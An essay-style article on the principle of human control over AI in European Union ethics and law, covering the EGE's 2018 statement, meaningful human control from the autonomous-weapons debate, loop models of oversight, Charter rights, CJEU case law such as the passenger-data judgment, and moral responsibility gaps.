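# Keeping humans in control of AI: human oversight, moral responsibility and the democratic values of the European Union

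## Where the principle comes from and what its terms mean

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the principle that people should decide what they hand over to AI systems, keep the power to correct or stop those systems, and answer for the results. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (2018) set out an early European version in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*, dated 9 March 2018. The group wrote that people rather than algorithms "should ultimately remain in control, and thus be morally responsible". The principle has since become part of European Union (EU) law, most visibly as a duty of human oversight. Human oversight is the assigned task of monitoring an AI system in use and intervening when needed.

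The group, known as the EGE, is an independent body that has advised the European Commission, the EU's executive, since 1991, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Fifteen members adopted the statement. Christiane Woopen chaired the group, and the sole rapporteur was Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft who also helped develop a philosophical theory of such control. The group's advice is not binding, and the members took sole responsibility for the statement's contents and warned that their views were not an official position of the Commission.

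### What the EGE claimed

The word "thus" leaves an argument unstated. People are not usually blamed for events they could not influence. The EGE also held that moral responsibility, "in whatever sense", cannot pass to technology. So if people lose control, nobody is morally responsible for any harm that results.

The EGE used "moral responsibility" for several things at once: causing an outcome, owing an account of it, owing compensation, deserving praise or blame, and having the duties of a role. In practice, one of these can apply without the others. An employer can owe compensation for an accident that nobody on the staff could have prevented, and a junior clerk can set off a harm without deserving blame for it. A person with only nominal control may therefore end up liable without being blameworthy. The EGE raised this concern when it asked whether people would become moral "crumple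 zones", inserted among machines just to absorb liability.

The sentence about control comes from the reflective first half of the statement. The second half is a list of nine "ethical principles and democratic prerequisites", which the EGE based on the values in the EU Treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights:

- human dignity
- autonomy
- responsibility
- justice, equity and solidarity
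- democracy
- rule of law and accountability
- security, safety, bodily and mental integrity
- data protection and privacy
- sustainability

The EGE did not define "democratic prerequisites" or say which of the nine items are principles and which are prerequisites. Several of the items concern control. Under dignity, the EGE wanted limits on how algorithms classify people, especially without their knowledge. Under responsibility, it wanted AI to serve a social and environmental good determined through democratic deliberation, and under democracy it wanted public debate to settle the key decisions on how to regulate AI. Control in this sense belongs to the public as well as to the system's operator. The item on the rule of law adds access to redress and a clear allocation of liability.

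The EGE used "autonomy" in its philosophical sense, meaning the capacity of persons to set norms for themselves and choose their own goals. Engineers, by contrast, call a system autonomous when it performs a task without human direction. The EGE tied autonomy to self-awareness and "self-authorship", reserved it for human beings, and put quotation marks around "autonomous" whenever it applied the word to machines. It concluded that no artefact, however advanced, has the moral standing or dignity of a person, and that it would be unethical to manage people like objects or data.

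The EGE asserted that machines lack autonomy in this sense but gave no reason why they always must, so its argument does not support the claim about every possible artefact. The principle of human control needs only the premise that the systems now used in offices, cars and weapons cannot take responsibility for what they do, which is far easier to accept.

In its entry on autonomy, the EGE also reasoned in the opposite direction. It wrote that human freedom translates into human responsibility "and thus control over and knowledge about" these systems. Here control follows from responsibility, whereas in the better-known sentence people are responsible because they have control. Both can be true. An official who had no real control over a system has an excuse if responsibility depends on control, and if responsibility also creates a claim to control, he can demand real control from those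 who design the system and those who hold him responsible for it.

The same entry requires technology to honour the human ability to choose "whether, when and how to delegate" decisions and actions. For example, a welfare office might consider using a fraud score, which is a software estimate of how likely a benefit claim is to be fraudulent. The office can refuse to use the score (whether). It can use it only for new claims, and never for disability benefits (when). It can use it to sort files for its staff, or to stop payments directly (how). The EGE added that systems must be transparent and predictable, because otherwise users could not intervene or terminate them when they thought morality required it.

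The phrase leaves open whose choice it is. The office delegates. The claimant, whose rent depends on the payment, chooses nothing.

### A phrase from the weapons debate

The EGE drew the idea from the principle of meaningful human control, which campaigners first put forward for weapons. Meaningful human control means enough control that others can rightly hold a person responsible for what a system does. The EGE cites a 2015 text by Article 36 (2016), a British not-for-profit organisation that works for public scrutiny of weapons and helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition.

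Similar words were used earlier. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, then a United Nations (UN) special rapporteur, told the UN Human Rights Council that people must "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", as Common Dreams (2013) reported. A year later Human Rights Watch (2014) asked governments at talks in Geneva to agree that such control should cover the targeting and kill decisions in every attack on people. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) urged governments to put the concept at the centre of their deliberations and credited Article 36 with the suggestion.

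Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it chooses targets using sensor data and a stored description of what to attack. The operator may not know which target it will strike, or when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A soldier who aims a rifle at someone has chosen that person, but someone who switches on an autonomous weapon has chosen a kind of target and perhaps an area and a period, so it is harder to say that he decided on any particular death. A welfare office that suspends every payment with a fraud score above a set threshold is in a similar position, because it chose the threshold without knowing whose payments would stop. This similarity is a good part of why the idea could be extended from weapons to offices.

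The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to the EGE, a majority of the treaty's parties had endorsed the principle that weapons systems "that require no meaningful human control should be prohibited". The EGE cited a 2016 UN General Assembly document as its source.

As worded, this claim does not hold up. The sentence is identical to a recommendation by Heyns and another special rapporteur, Maina Kiai, that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quoted in *UN rapporteurs call for ban*. The recommendation comes from their *Joint report on the proper management of assemblies* (Kiai and Heyns, 2016), written for the Human Rights Council about the handling of demonstrations. Special rapporteurs are independent experts, and their recommendations do not commit any state. The UN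 issues papers for that council as General Assembly documents, which probably explains the reference.

Support among governments was wide, though. At the Geneva meeting of April 2015 Human Rights Watch (2015) counted nearly two-thirds of the government statements as citing the need for meaningful human control. That is a share of the governments that spoke on one morning, by an advocate's count, and a government can cite the need without accepting a prohibition. Support for a ban looked much thinner. The Russian news site Saint-Petersburg.ru, in *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов остались без поддержки в ООН*, citing the newspaper Kommersant, reported a round of talks in which 88 states took part and 26 came out against such weapons. Human Rights Watch and IHRC, in *Areas of Alignment* (2021), did claim a majority of the parties, but for a new treaty, and three years after the EGE wrote.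 (IHRC is Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.)

In 2018 most governments seem to have shared a phrase without having agreed on what it meant. A month after the EGE's statement, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) was still pressing them to agree on "what constitutes acceptable human control", and the EGE wrote that attention now had to turn to the meaning of the term.

The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for government experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). There is still no binding rule specific to these weapons. The month before the conference ended, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly. However, the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can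 block an agreement, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), in which employers, workers and other civil-society groups advise the EU institutions, called for human control over civilian AI before the EGE did. It adopted its own-initiative opinion *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) on 31 May that year. The rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, called for a "human-in-command approach". She wanted people to have not only technical control but also the power to decide "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", as she put it in the EESC's press release *Artificial Intelligence*. Nine months later the EGE asked for almost the same three choices. It did not cite the Committee, so it may have borrowed the idea, or the idea may simply have become common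 by then.

According to Agence Europe, Muller also wanted the degree of risk to determine whether a person or a machine decides. Where the risk is high, a person should decide, perhaps with a machine's help. Elsewhere, a machine may decide if a person can explain its reasons. She thought criminal liability for machines was absurd because "there will always be a natural person to pursue". There probably will be, but that person may not deserve it, which is the EGE's worry about crumple zones.

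The two lines of advice came together in a single expert group, which the Commission announced on 9 March 2018, the date on the EGE's statement. According to EU Reporter, Muller welcomed the announcement as an answer to the Committee's requests. In a notice carried by WiredGov, the Commission said that the group's guidelines would build on the EGE's statement. *Towards a responsible innovation* records that the High-Level Expert Group on AI started work in June 2018 with 52 members from academia, industry and civil society. A first draft that December drew more than 500 comments. The final text followed on 8 April 2019 and set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The European Commission's page presenting the text, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), lists "human agency and oversight" first and says that developers and users can achieve oversight through human-in-the-loop,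 human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches.

With a **human-in-the-loop**, no output takes effect until a person has acted on it. For example, if the software gives a family's claim a score of 87 out of 100, a caseworker reviews the score and the documents and decides whether to stop the payment. Until she decides, the family still gets its money.

With a **human-on-the-loop**, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The software suspends every payment with a score above 80, and the caseworker watches a list of suspensions and can release any of them. If she is ill that week, the family goes without the money. In practice, the two arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. This also affects who is harmed when the overseer, the natural person the office has assigned to oversee the system, is slow or distracted.

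**Human-in-command** means authority over the whole activity of the system, including whether and when to use it. In the example, this authority lies with the head of the office, or with the council or ministry above it. They decide whether to score claimants, for which benefits, the score above which staff or software should act, and when to switch the system off. The caseworker who reads each file has none of these powers.

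Human-in-command is compatible with either of the other two arrangements, so the three terms do not form a scale from more control to less. An office can also have a caseworker in the loop for every decision and nobody in command. Suppose the supplier sets the threshold, the contract runs for ten years, and no manager can say why the office scores claims at all. A caseworker then makes each decision, but the public cannot identify who chose to score claims this way. Muller's "if, when and how" and the EGE's "whether, when and how" both concern that choice.

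### From guidelines to law

The guidelines were not binding either. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation with a policy manager in the expert group, pointed out in *Laying down the law on AI* that the framework was voluntary and called it only a first step. The group tested its assessment list with volunteers until December 2019 and in July 2020 turned it into a checklist that developers and deployers could use to assess themselves.

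That October, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee called the expert group's principles a good starting point that "cannot ensure that developers, deployers and users act fairly", in its *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020). It held that ethical principles work only where they are also written into law and someone identifiable checks compliance. The Parliament cannot propose such a law itself, so the committee used the Treaty article that lets the Parliament request a proposal from the Commission. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024. Article 14 of the Act is titled "Human oversight" and uses none of the three loop terms.

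In EU law, the Treaties and the Charter rank above regulations. The Treaties are the agreements by which the member states created the Union. They set out its values, including human dignity and democracy, and limit the matters on which it may legislate. The Charter of Fundamental Rights is a catalogue of rights, from dignity and privacy to a fair trial. Since December 2009 it has had the same legal value as the Treaties, and it binds the EU institutions, as well as the member states when they implement EU law. Regulations apply directly in every member state, and the EU's Court of Justice can declare them invalid if they conflict with the Treaties or the Charter. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the use of personal data and includes a rule on decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act, also a regulation, governs AI systems. It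 bans some practices and attaches its strictest duties, including human oversight, to the classes of use it calls high-risk.

The AI Act also has its own names for the parties in the welfare office example. The company that developed the fraud score and sells it under its own name is the provider. The office, which uses the score under its own authority, is the deployer. The claimant, about whom the office makes a decision with the score's help, is the affected person.

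## How EU treaty values and Charter rights support a duty of human control

The EGE did not name any article of the Treaties or the Charter as the basis for its nine principles. This omission matters because the articles bind different bodies and allow different exceptions. A welfare office whose software automatically stops payments could breach one article while complying with the others.

The table below reconstructs the missing links by pairing the EGE's entries on dignity, justice, democracy, the rule of law and data protection with the articles closest to them in wording or purpose. None of these articles mentions machines. TEU stands for the Treaty on European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties.

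| Provision | What it contains | Support for human control | Where the support stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2 TEU | The Union's founding values, among them human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights | Dignity and democracy become common standards for all member states | No rule on who or what may take a decision |
| Article 9 TEU | Equality of citizens, who should receive equal attention from EU institutions | A reason against giving some citizens an official and others a machine | Software that treats everyone alike would comply |
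| Article 10 TEU | Representative democracy and the right to take part in democratic life | Elected, answerable people should choose what to delegate | Concerns the government of the Union, not single decisions |
| Article 11 TEU | Public exchange of views, consultation and the citizens' initiative | Public debate before the EU adopts rules on AI | A right to be heard on policy, not to settle it |
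| Charter, Article 1 | Human dignity is inviolable | A limit on treating people as objects | No definition of dignity |
| Charter, Article 8 | Fair processing of personal data, with access, correction and an independent authority | People can find and correct what a system holds about them | Allows processing by machine |
| Charter, Article 21 | A ban on discrimination | A reason to check outputs for bias | Any check that works will do, human or not |
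| Charter, Article 41 | The right to a hearing, to one's file and to reasons | Someone must consider objections and explain the decision | Binds EU bodies only |
| Charter, Article 47 | An effective remedy and a fair hearing before an independent tribunal | A court can examine the decision and overturn it | Comes after the decision |

Articles 9 to 11 TEU are mainly relevant to human-in-command. They concern who chooses a policy and who can object to it, and do not settle whether a caseworker must read a particular file. For individual decisions, the case for human control rests mainly on the Charter. It supports three arguments for involving a human, based on dignity, the harm that review can prevent, and fair procedure. People often treat these as a single argument, but they lead to different conclusions once a machine decides more accurately than people do.

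### Dignity and authorship

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) called dignity the foundation of human rights and inferred that "meaningful human intervention and participation must be possible" in matters that concern people. It also rejected managing people as objects or data. If machines can manage people only in that way, then a human must make the decisions about them.

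This argument does not depend on accuracy, so a more accurate machine would not defeat it. But insisting on human judgment can then mean accepting more mistakes. Suppose caseworkers wrongly stop 50 payments in every thousand and the software wrongly stops 20. Keeping the caseworkers would leave 30 more families without their rent money so that a person could judge each case. Those families might not feel respected. Many people would accept such a trade-off for prison sentences, but it is much harder to accept for housing benefit.

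Taken strictly, the argument also requires a human in every decision about a person, because people have dignity in trivial cases as well as important ones. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats dignity as part of the substance of the Charter's rights, so governments must respect it even when they restrict a right. If dignity gave people a right to a human decision, that right could therefore have no exception for routine cases, and every tax refund that software calculates without an official would violate the Charter. Yet Article 22 of the GDPR allows some fully automated decisions, with safeguards. Either the GDPR has conflicted with the Charter since 2018, or dignity does not require a human to make every decision. The second is far more plausible, and it fits the EGE's position, since the EGE says only that intervention "must be possible".

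In April 2026, the CJEU found a breach of Article 1 of the Charter for the first time (De Groot, 2026, *Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values*). A Hungarian law of 2021 had restricted minors' access to content about homosexuality and gender reassignment, and its title referred to people convicted of paedophilia. The Court found that the law stigmatised a minority and treated its members as a threat to society. People had drafted the law and voted for it, but their involvement did not protect the dignity of those it targeted.

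Software could stigmatise people too. The EGE compared social scoring to a caste system, because it constructs "different kinds of people" where there are only different properties. If a fraud score marked most residents of a Roma neighbourhood as suspects, it would still stigmatise them even if a caseworker signed each score. Dignity is a better ground for limiting what an office may do to people than for requiring a human to make the decision.

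Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue more specifically that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They add that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, a record may show that a claimant missed an appointment, but not that her child was in hospital that morning. This argument improves on the bare appeal to dignity because it identifies what automation leaves out. However, it also depends partly on what machines can do, so a system that took such circumstances into account would weaken it. Solove and Matsumi also observe that humans often perform badly when they review algorithmic output, so adding a reviewer may not restore what automation left out.

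The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) offers a test that does not depend on dignity alone. The key question is whether AI expands or diminishes "human authorship" and the conditions for responsible action. People are authors in this sense when they act consciously, freely and with their own intentions. Julian Nida-Rümelin, the Council's vice-chair, said in a Council press release that AI cannot substitute for human intelligence, responsibility or judgment.

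Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology who helped draft the opinion, explained it in a statement that Landgraf issued for the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. He insisted that humans "continue to have the last word" and worried particularly about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output when one's own judgement should prevail. He also said that even the complete delegation of decisions to AI can serve human autonomy. These positions are compatible only if having the last word means that humans can decide what to delegate and can take it back, which is human-in-command. For decisions on "human fates", he also wanted expert human control.

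So the authorship test does not require a human in every decision. Accuracy counts, because a better diagnosis gives a patient more to choose from, but it does not settle the matter. The test can give opposite results for an office and a claimant. Software that sorts files may free a caseworker to exercise her judgement but delay a claimant's payment, leaving him with fewer choices than before. The test needs a rule about whose authorship comes first, and "human authorship" does not supply one.

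### Review as protection against error

Another argument for human control rests only on the harm it prevents. Software makes mistakes that can violate rights such as data protection and non-discrimination, and a person who checks the output may catch some of these mistakes.

Whether he prevents any depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that he mistakenly reverses. Without review the error rate is *e*. With review it is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

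*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the wrong outputs. If the machine is wrong one time in five, he improves the results as long as he wrongly changes fewer than one in eight of the right outputs. If the machine is wrong one time in a hundred, he must wrongly change fewer than about one in two hundred. The argument can therefore still hold when the machine is more accurate than the reviewer would be on his own. But greater accuracy raises the standard he has to meet, and past some point even a conscientious official makes the results worse.

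The inequality gives all errors equal weight, but an office need not. If wrongly stopping a family's payment is much worse than wrongly continuing one, staff can review only the stops. If testing the software on samples prevents more harm than case-by-case review, the office can do that instead. The argument does not require a human in every decision. The values of *d* and *f* for real officials are an empirical question that the Charter cannot settle.

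### Someone who listens and gives reasons

Fair procedure gives the human another task. Under Article 41 of the Charter, people have the right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure against them, and the authority must give reasons for its decision. According to *Article 41* (Fink and Gentile, 2023), the CJEU requires the authority to consider the person's views and address them in its reasons. The reasons must be clear enough for a court to assess whether the decision is lawful and for the person to decide whether to contest it.

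Fink and Gentile imagine a traveller whom an AI system has classed as a security risk. If the officer who refuses her entry cannot tell what led to the classification, the only explanation he can give is "because the AI system said so", which does not meet the standard. The decision is then defective even with a human in the loop, because the officer does not understand it well enough to explain it.

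Fink and Gentile leave open whether the listener must be human, though they suggest that Article 22 of the GDPR supports that view. The reasons given must state the actual grounds of the decision, and the claimant also needs someone with the authority to change the result and the duty to answer for refusing. Software can take in an objection and produce a text that reads like reasons, but a fluent explanation written afterwards may not state the actual grounds. A machine might one day be able to state them, but it cannot answer for a refusal, at least if the EGE is right that responsibility cannot pass to technology.

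This argument holds even if automated decisions become more accurate, because someone who rightly loses her benefit is still entitled to know why. It does not require a human in every decision. The right to a hearing concerns adverse measures, so an office can let software approve a claim that it pays in full. The hearing normally comes before the measure, so a system that stops the rent money and then waits for a complaint offers the hearing too late. For adverse decisions, this is the strongest argument from the Charter, and it favours a human-in-the-loop over a human-on-the-loop.

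Article 41 also provides for compensation for damage, but only where the breach is sufficiently serious. The CJEU has treated reasonable reliance on another authority's assessment as relevant to whether a breach is serious enough. Fink and Gentile warn that if reliance on an AI system's recommendation were treated the same way, people would find it hard to win such claims.

### A right to a human decision

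The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that none of this establishes a general right. He considers four possible grounds for one: accuracy across the population, the person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment by the state, and harm to others. He finds all four inadequate. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he instead proposes a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

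In an essay for the magazine Psyche, Huq gives an example of how appeals to a human can do harm. Suppose an algorithm grades students, and mainly wealthy parents object to low grades that were correct. Fallible officials give way to some of them, and the overall error rate rises. Huq would rather people were entitled to treatment by a well-calibrated instrument, with review of the tool's overall performance. A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the claims it gives an 80 per cent chance of fraud are fraudulent.

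An office can avoid the problem in the grading example, where only the confident and well-off appeal, by reviewing every adverse decision without waiting for a complaint. Calibration also leaves a problem that Huq's proposal does not solve. If 80 per cent of the claims with a given score are fraudulent, 20 per cent are honest, and even a perfectly calibrated tool that flags that score will flag those honest claimants too. An honest claimant needs someone to look at her bank statements, even when the tool works as intended.

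A human decision may also have value apart from its results. John Tasioulas (2023), who directs Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, began his Elson Ethics Lecture with the question of how people should live, which for him includes what it means to flourish as a human being. Someone who starts from that question can hold that a hearing before a fellow human has value even when it leaves the error rate unchanged. That supports offering a human decision to people who want one, but it is a poor reason to impose one on a claimant who would prefer a quick and accurate answer from a machine. The Regulatory Review essay suggests that public preferences may in time shift toward machine decisions.

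Huq's argument against a universal right is stronger than the arguments for one. It is less convincing against a narrower right that would let a person facing a serious adverse decision have a human with real authority consider the case.

### Air passengers and the *Ligue des droits humains* judgment

The CJEU has dealt with most of these considerations in one case about airline data. A 2016 directive requires airlines to send passenger name records (PNR), the data they collect with a booking, to a national police unit. This covers everyone who flies between the EU and other countries, and member states may extend it to flights within the EU. The unit's software compares the records with databases and with "pre-determined criteria" before passengers arrive or depart. Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), quotes the Commission's example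 of such criteria: a passenger on a known drug route who bought the ticket at the last moment and paid in cash. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights organisation, challenged the scheme, and the Court ruled on it in June 2022.

The Court had examined a similar scheme in 2017, in Opinion 1/15 on a planned agreement to share passenger data with Canada. It held that automated analysis of unverified data against preset models always has some margin of error, and that the depth of the intrusion depends mainly on the models and databases. By 2022 the Court had figures showing that officials who reviewed the software's matches in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six of the people identified had been matched wrongly.

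The Court called the interference with privacy and data protection "undeniably serious" because the surveillance was continuous and aimed at everyone, but it upheld the directive. Article 52(1) of the Charter allows limits on rights if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of those rights, and are necessary and proportionate to an aim of general interest. The Court found that the directive respected the essence of the rights, partly because the data covered only certain aspects of private life, mainly air travel. It also accepted that fighting terrorism and serious crime can justify even serious interferences.

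The Court still had to explain how a system that is usually wrong about the people it flags can be suited to its purpose. It answered, in paragraph 124, that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of later verification by non-automated means. The scheme is therefore defensible only with human review. This reasoning belongs to the argument from harm, and the figures support it. When *e* is five sixths, a reviewer who catches more than a fifth of the false matches reduces the number of errors, even if he also rejects every true match. But the number of errors is not the only thing that matters, because a unit that rejected every true match would be useless to the police.

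A match was counted as wrong if an official dismissed it, so the figure also fails to measure independently how often officials dismissed a real suspect or passed on an innocent traveller.

Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula, in Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), argue that the Court never dealt with the cause of the false matches, which is that terrorists and serious criminals are a tiny fraction of all passengers. Software far better than anything in use might flag 99 per cent of real suspects and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. If 1,000 of 100 million passengers were real suspects, it would flag 990 of them and about 100,000 innocent people, so roughly 99 matches in 100 would be wrong. The Court did not say how many false matches would be too many. Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that officials who face thousands of them can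 engage meaningfully with each one.

The Court also limited the software that police may use. In paragraph 194 it held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". This limit rests on the wording of one directive and is not a general ban on machine learning. A model that engineers train on old cases, freeze and submit to an official for approval may be allowed, though Gerards finds the passage ambiguous and reads it as permitting machine learning only under very strict conditions.

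Paragraph 195 gives the Court's reasons for the rule against self-modification, and they apply more widely than the rule itself. Because such technology is opaque, the Court wrote, it might be impossible to understand why a program produced a match. Individual review could then become redundant, and passengers might lose their effective remedy under Article 47 because they could not show that the result was discriminatory. A model that has stopped learning can be just as opaque as one that continues to learn, so if opacity endangers the remedy, a rule against self-modification removes only part of the danger. This argument concerns fair procedure, and making the program more accurate would not answer it.

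Paragraphs 202 to 213 contain the most detailed account of human review in the judgment. Suppose the software flags a woman who booked late and paid in cash. An official in the police unit must review the match individually to find out whether it is false and to exclude discrimination. The member state must lay down clear and precise rules for the review, and the unit needs objective criteria for it. If nothing in her case raises a reasonable suspicion, or if there is reason to believe that the processing discriminates, the official must not pass her name on. The unit must keep a record of the review so that others can check it.

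If he passes her name on, the authority that receives it may not take a decision that has adverse legal effects on her, or significantly affects her, based only on the automated result. Where the official and the software disagree, the authority must, where applicable, give preference to the official's assessment. It must make sure she can understand how the criteria and programs work so she can decide whether to go to court, though it need not show her the criteria at that stage. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. She must be able to examine them too, unless state security is under threat. The data protection officer and the national supervisory authority monitor the processing separately.

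Even here the Court required officials to review only the passengers whom the software flags. This limit makes sense if the aim is to protect passengers from false suspicion, but it means that the review cannot catch suspects whom the software misses.

The duty of review also began in the directive's text. The Court interpreted that text in the light of the Charter and made the review a condition of the scheme's suitability, but it did not derive a right to human review from the Charter alone. A legislature that wanted to drop the review from a similar scheme would have to show that the scheme was proportionate without it. That looks hopeless when five in six matches are wrong. If only one in a thousand were wrong, the argument from harm would be much weaker, and the Court would have to decide how much of its reasoning rested on Article 47.

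Gerards thinks the human intervention is the less valuable part of the judgment. Officials stereotype too, so their review may replace one risk of discrimination with another. She expects more from documentation, clear criteria and access for courts and supervisors. She is probably right about discrimination, but several of those safeguards apply to the official's own review and would do little without it. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a more hostile commentary, objects that the Court upheld indiscriminate surveillance and saved the directive by adding limits, some of which have no basis in its text.

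### Where the Charter stops

The Charter does not explicitly grant a right to a human decision. The closest provision in EU law is Article 22 of the GDPR, which the CJEU applied to credit scores in its *SCHUFA* judgment. The GDPR ranks below the Charter, so the Parliament and the Council can amend it through the ordinary legislative procedure, which they cannot use to amend the Charter.

Article 51 limits the Charter's reach in the member states to cases in which they implement EU law. Article 41 is narrower and binds only the EU's bodies. Fink and Gentile explain that a general principle of good administration, which the Court developed in its case law, fills much of that gap because it also binds national authorities when they act within EU law. They consider it an open question whether the principle can extend to private companies that exercise something like public power.

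The claimant at the welfare office can rely on the Charter only if EU law applies to her case. A purely national housing benefit may have no connection with EU law, but once the office feeds her personal data into a fraud score, the GDPR normally applies, and the Charter applies with it. In *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU*, published by the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS), Lucia Serena Rossi, a former judge of the CJEU, describes the Charter as the "shadow" of EU law. Every EU regulation on data or AI therefore extends the range of cases in which people can rely on the Charter.

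Where the Charter does apply, Article 52(1) lets the legislature restrict most of its rights, as the airline case showed. No public interest can justify restricting human dignity or the essence of a right. The legislature would be unable to restrict a right to a human decision only if that right were part of one of these, and the Court has not held that it is, either in the passenger judgment or in the Hungarian one.

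### The values of Article 2 in court

In earlier cases the CJEU had applied Article 2 TEU through other provisions that gave its values concrete form, such as Article 19 TEU on the courts. In *Commission v Hungary* (21 April 2026), the Full Court, in which all the judges sit, found for the first time that a member state had breached Article 2 itself. The Court rejected Hungary's argument that only the political procedure in Article 7 TEU could protect these values. It held that Article 2 is "not a mere statement of policy guidelines or intentions" and that the Commission can rely on it in an ordinary action against a member state for failure to fulfil its obligations. It also held that Hungary could not use its national identity as an excuse.

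The values are therefore enforceable as a separate ground, but only against "manifest and particularly serious breaches". Violations of several Charter rights may indicate such a breach, and the Court had already found that the Hungarian law violated four: dignity, private life, freedom of expression and non-discrimination. It had also found violations of EU rules on services and media. Río Santos (2026) remarks in *Making Article 2 TEU Justiciable* that the operative part looks at first glance like an ordinary internal-market ruling. Nobody yet knows whether a case could be based on Article 2 alone. De Groot reads the judgment as requiring no connection with another Treaty provision, while Rossi finds it hard to imagine a breach this serious that would leave the rest of EU law unaffected.

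On Rossi's reading, a single act of discrimination may breach the Charter without breaching Article 2. A breach of Article 2 requires structural rules that produce massive and systemic violations, with a clear regression in the protection of values, a significant scale and a significant impact on society. One benefit decision made without human review would fall far short of these conditions. A national law that used automated systems to treat a whole minority as suspects might meet them, but because of how it treated the minority, and the same would be true if officials applied the law by hand.

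She also argues that individuals cannot rely on Article 2 by itself in a national court, because some of its values, such as freedom, are not clear and precise enough. The Court has not ruled on this directly. In a later case, *Orbán*, it refused to let a national court use Article 2 alone to make the Charter apply when the relevant EU legislation did not yet apply.

Commentators who welcome the result have criticised the Court's reasoning. On Verfassungsblog, *Heavy Artillery, Light Reasoning* (2026) calls the new standard significant but doctrinally thin, and *A Hierarchy of Harms* (2026) objects that the threshold favours visible harms and departs from the dignity of the individual. The second objection has particular force for automated decisions. The Hungarian law that associated gay people with paedophilia was published, and anyone could read its title. By contrast, a fraud score affects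 scattered people, many of whom do not know it exists, and the harm may be discovered only after years of complaints.

The judgment also adds little legal support for the EGE's democratic prerequisites. The Court found breaches of dignity, equality and human rights. It did not have to decide what democracy, which is also an Article 2 value, requires of a government that delegates decisions to machines. For now, a claimant whose payment has stopped will have a stronger case under Article 47 and the GDPR than under the Article 2 value of democracy.

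## When a person in control is also morally responsible

Control does not make a person responsible in every sense the EGE meant. The group wrote that people in control are "thus" morally responsible, and it meant this to cover blame as well as causation, accountability, liability and the duties of a role. But a court can order the welfare office to resume a payment without deciding whether anyone deserves blame for stopping it.

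Suppose a caseworker clicks "approve" on a fraud flag and the office wrongly stops a family's rent money. Her click helped cause this, whatever she knew. She owes an explanation of what she looked at and why she clicked. Her duties came with the job, so she had them before she opened the file. The office will probably compensate the family. Blame is harder to judge. If the flag looked sound and she had no way of finding the mistake, she had some control over the payment but does not deserve blame for stopping it.

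The law makes a similar distinction. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that some forms of civil liability need only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Their paper came out nine days before the EGE's statement, for which van den Hoven was rapporteur, and the two share an almost identical sentence. The paper's version concerns "relevant decisions about (lethal) military operations". The EGE left those words out, and so applied a principle that campaigners had written for commanders to every clerk and driver. A commander may spend days planning one attack, while a caseworker with four minutes per file decides about a hundred claims a day.

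### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers accept that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had some control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. Andreas Matthias, in his work on learning machines, uses a version that requires her to know the particular facts surrounding her action, be able to decide freely, and have a suitable set of alternatives to choose from.

Whether ignorance excuses a mistake depends on why the person did not know. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle has an excuse, but a nurse who never read the label does not. The cause of the ignorance often arises well before the mistake.

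The two conditions also seem to affect each other, at least in people's minds. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This shows how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. Still, an office that takes away its staff's real choices should expect them to feel less responsible for the results, and perhaps to try less hard.

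### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over some machines to be responsible for what those machines do. He began with ordinary machines, which come with a manual that lists what the machine will do when someone uses it properly. In this way, control passes from the manufacturer to the user. If someone uses a candle normally and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users do not expect candles to explode.

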